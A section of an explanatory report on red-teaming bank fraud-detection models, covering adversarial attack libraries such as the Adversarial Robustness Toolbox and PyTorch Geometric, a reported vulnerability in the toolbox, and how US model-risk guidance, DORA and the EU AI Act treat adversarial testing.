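Counterfit takes many of its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a Python library that began at IBM. The Linux Foundation AI & Data now hosts the library, according to *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools. It covers evasion, poisoning, model extraction and attacks that infer private information. It works with XGBoost, LightGBM and scikit-learn as well as neural networks, so it suits banks that score tabular data with boosted trees. Its documentation lists no attacks on graphs, and the two entries called GRAPHITE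 attack images.

The latest version of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox in June 2026 was 1.20.1, from July 2025, according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*. Averlon's *CVE-2026-31228* describes a critical flaw in versions up to and including 1.20.1. A component for running tests on the Kubeflow platform runs some user-supplied text as code, so an attacker who can submit a test could take over the machine. A red team has good reason to run the library in isolation, because the same machine may hold the bank's model and customer data.

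For graphs, PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.contrib* module includes two attacks, PRBCD and GRBCD, which use the block-by-block search that Heijmans and colleagues adapted to payments. The module carries a warning that its code is experimental and may be unstable. A Debian listing shows that version 2.7.0 of PyTorch Geometric comes with example programs for both evasion and poisoning.

These tools don't account for what a fraudster controls, so a red team has to write its own layer between the attack and the model. This layer turns each proposed change into payments or new accounts, applies the costs, and recalculates the features. Writing it is likely to take more work than running the attack.

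### What do the rules require?

In April 2026, the three main US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The new guidance covers development, validation, monitoring and governance, and it recommends that banks validate models they buy from suppliers. It doesn't mention adversarial tests or red teams. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow the guidance, but regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor management of models.

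The OCC, which supervises national banks, also withdrew a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The OCC said the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and AI agents, which the new guidance excludes.

The guidance also excludes simple rules with no statistical basis. Suppose a bank screens payments with a fixed limit, a GNN and a language model that reviews the GNN's alerts. The guidance would cover only the GNN, although a fraudster has to get past all three. The Federal Reserve advises banks to consider how models interact, but a red team that tests the whole system would go beyond the guidance.

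In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) comes closer to requiring a red team. Under Article 26, financial firms selected by the authorities must carry out threat-led penetration tests, normally at least every three years. In these tests, a team imitates real attackers' methods against the live systems behind a firm's critical functions. The article doesn't mention machine-learning models, but a test could include a fraud model that supports a critical function. Even then, the testers may focus on breaking into the network and never try to mislead the model. Attacking a live fraud model is also riskier than attacking an isolated copy. For example, the bank could later train on false labels created during the test.

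Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect, Article 15 will require those systems to be resilient against attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent and detect data poisoning, model poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but it exempts systems used to detect financial fraud from that category. Article 15 would therefore probably not apply to a model that only looks for stolen cards, but it probably would apply to a lender's model that lowers an applicant's credit score because of links to people who defaulted, even if both models used the same graph and the same kind of GNN.
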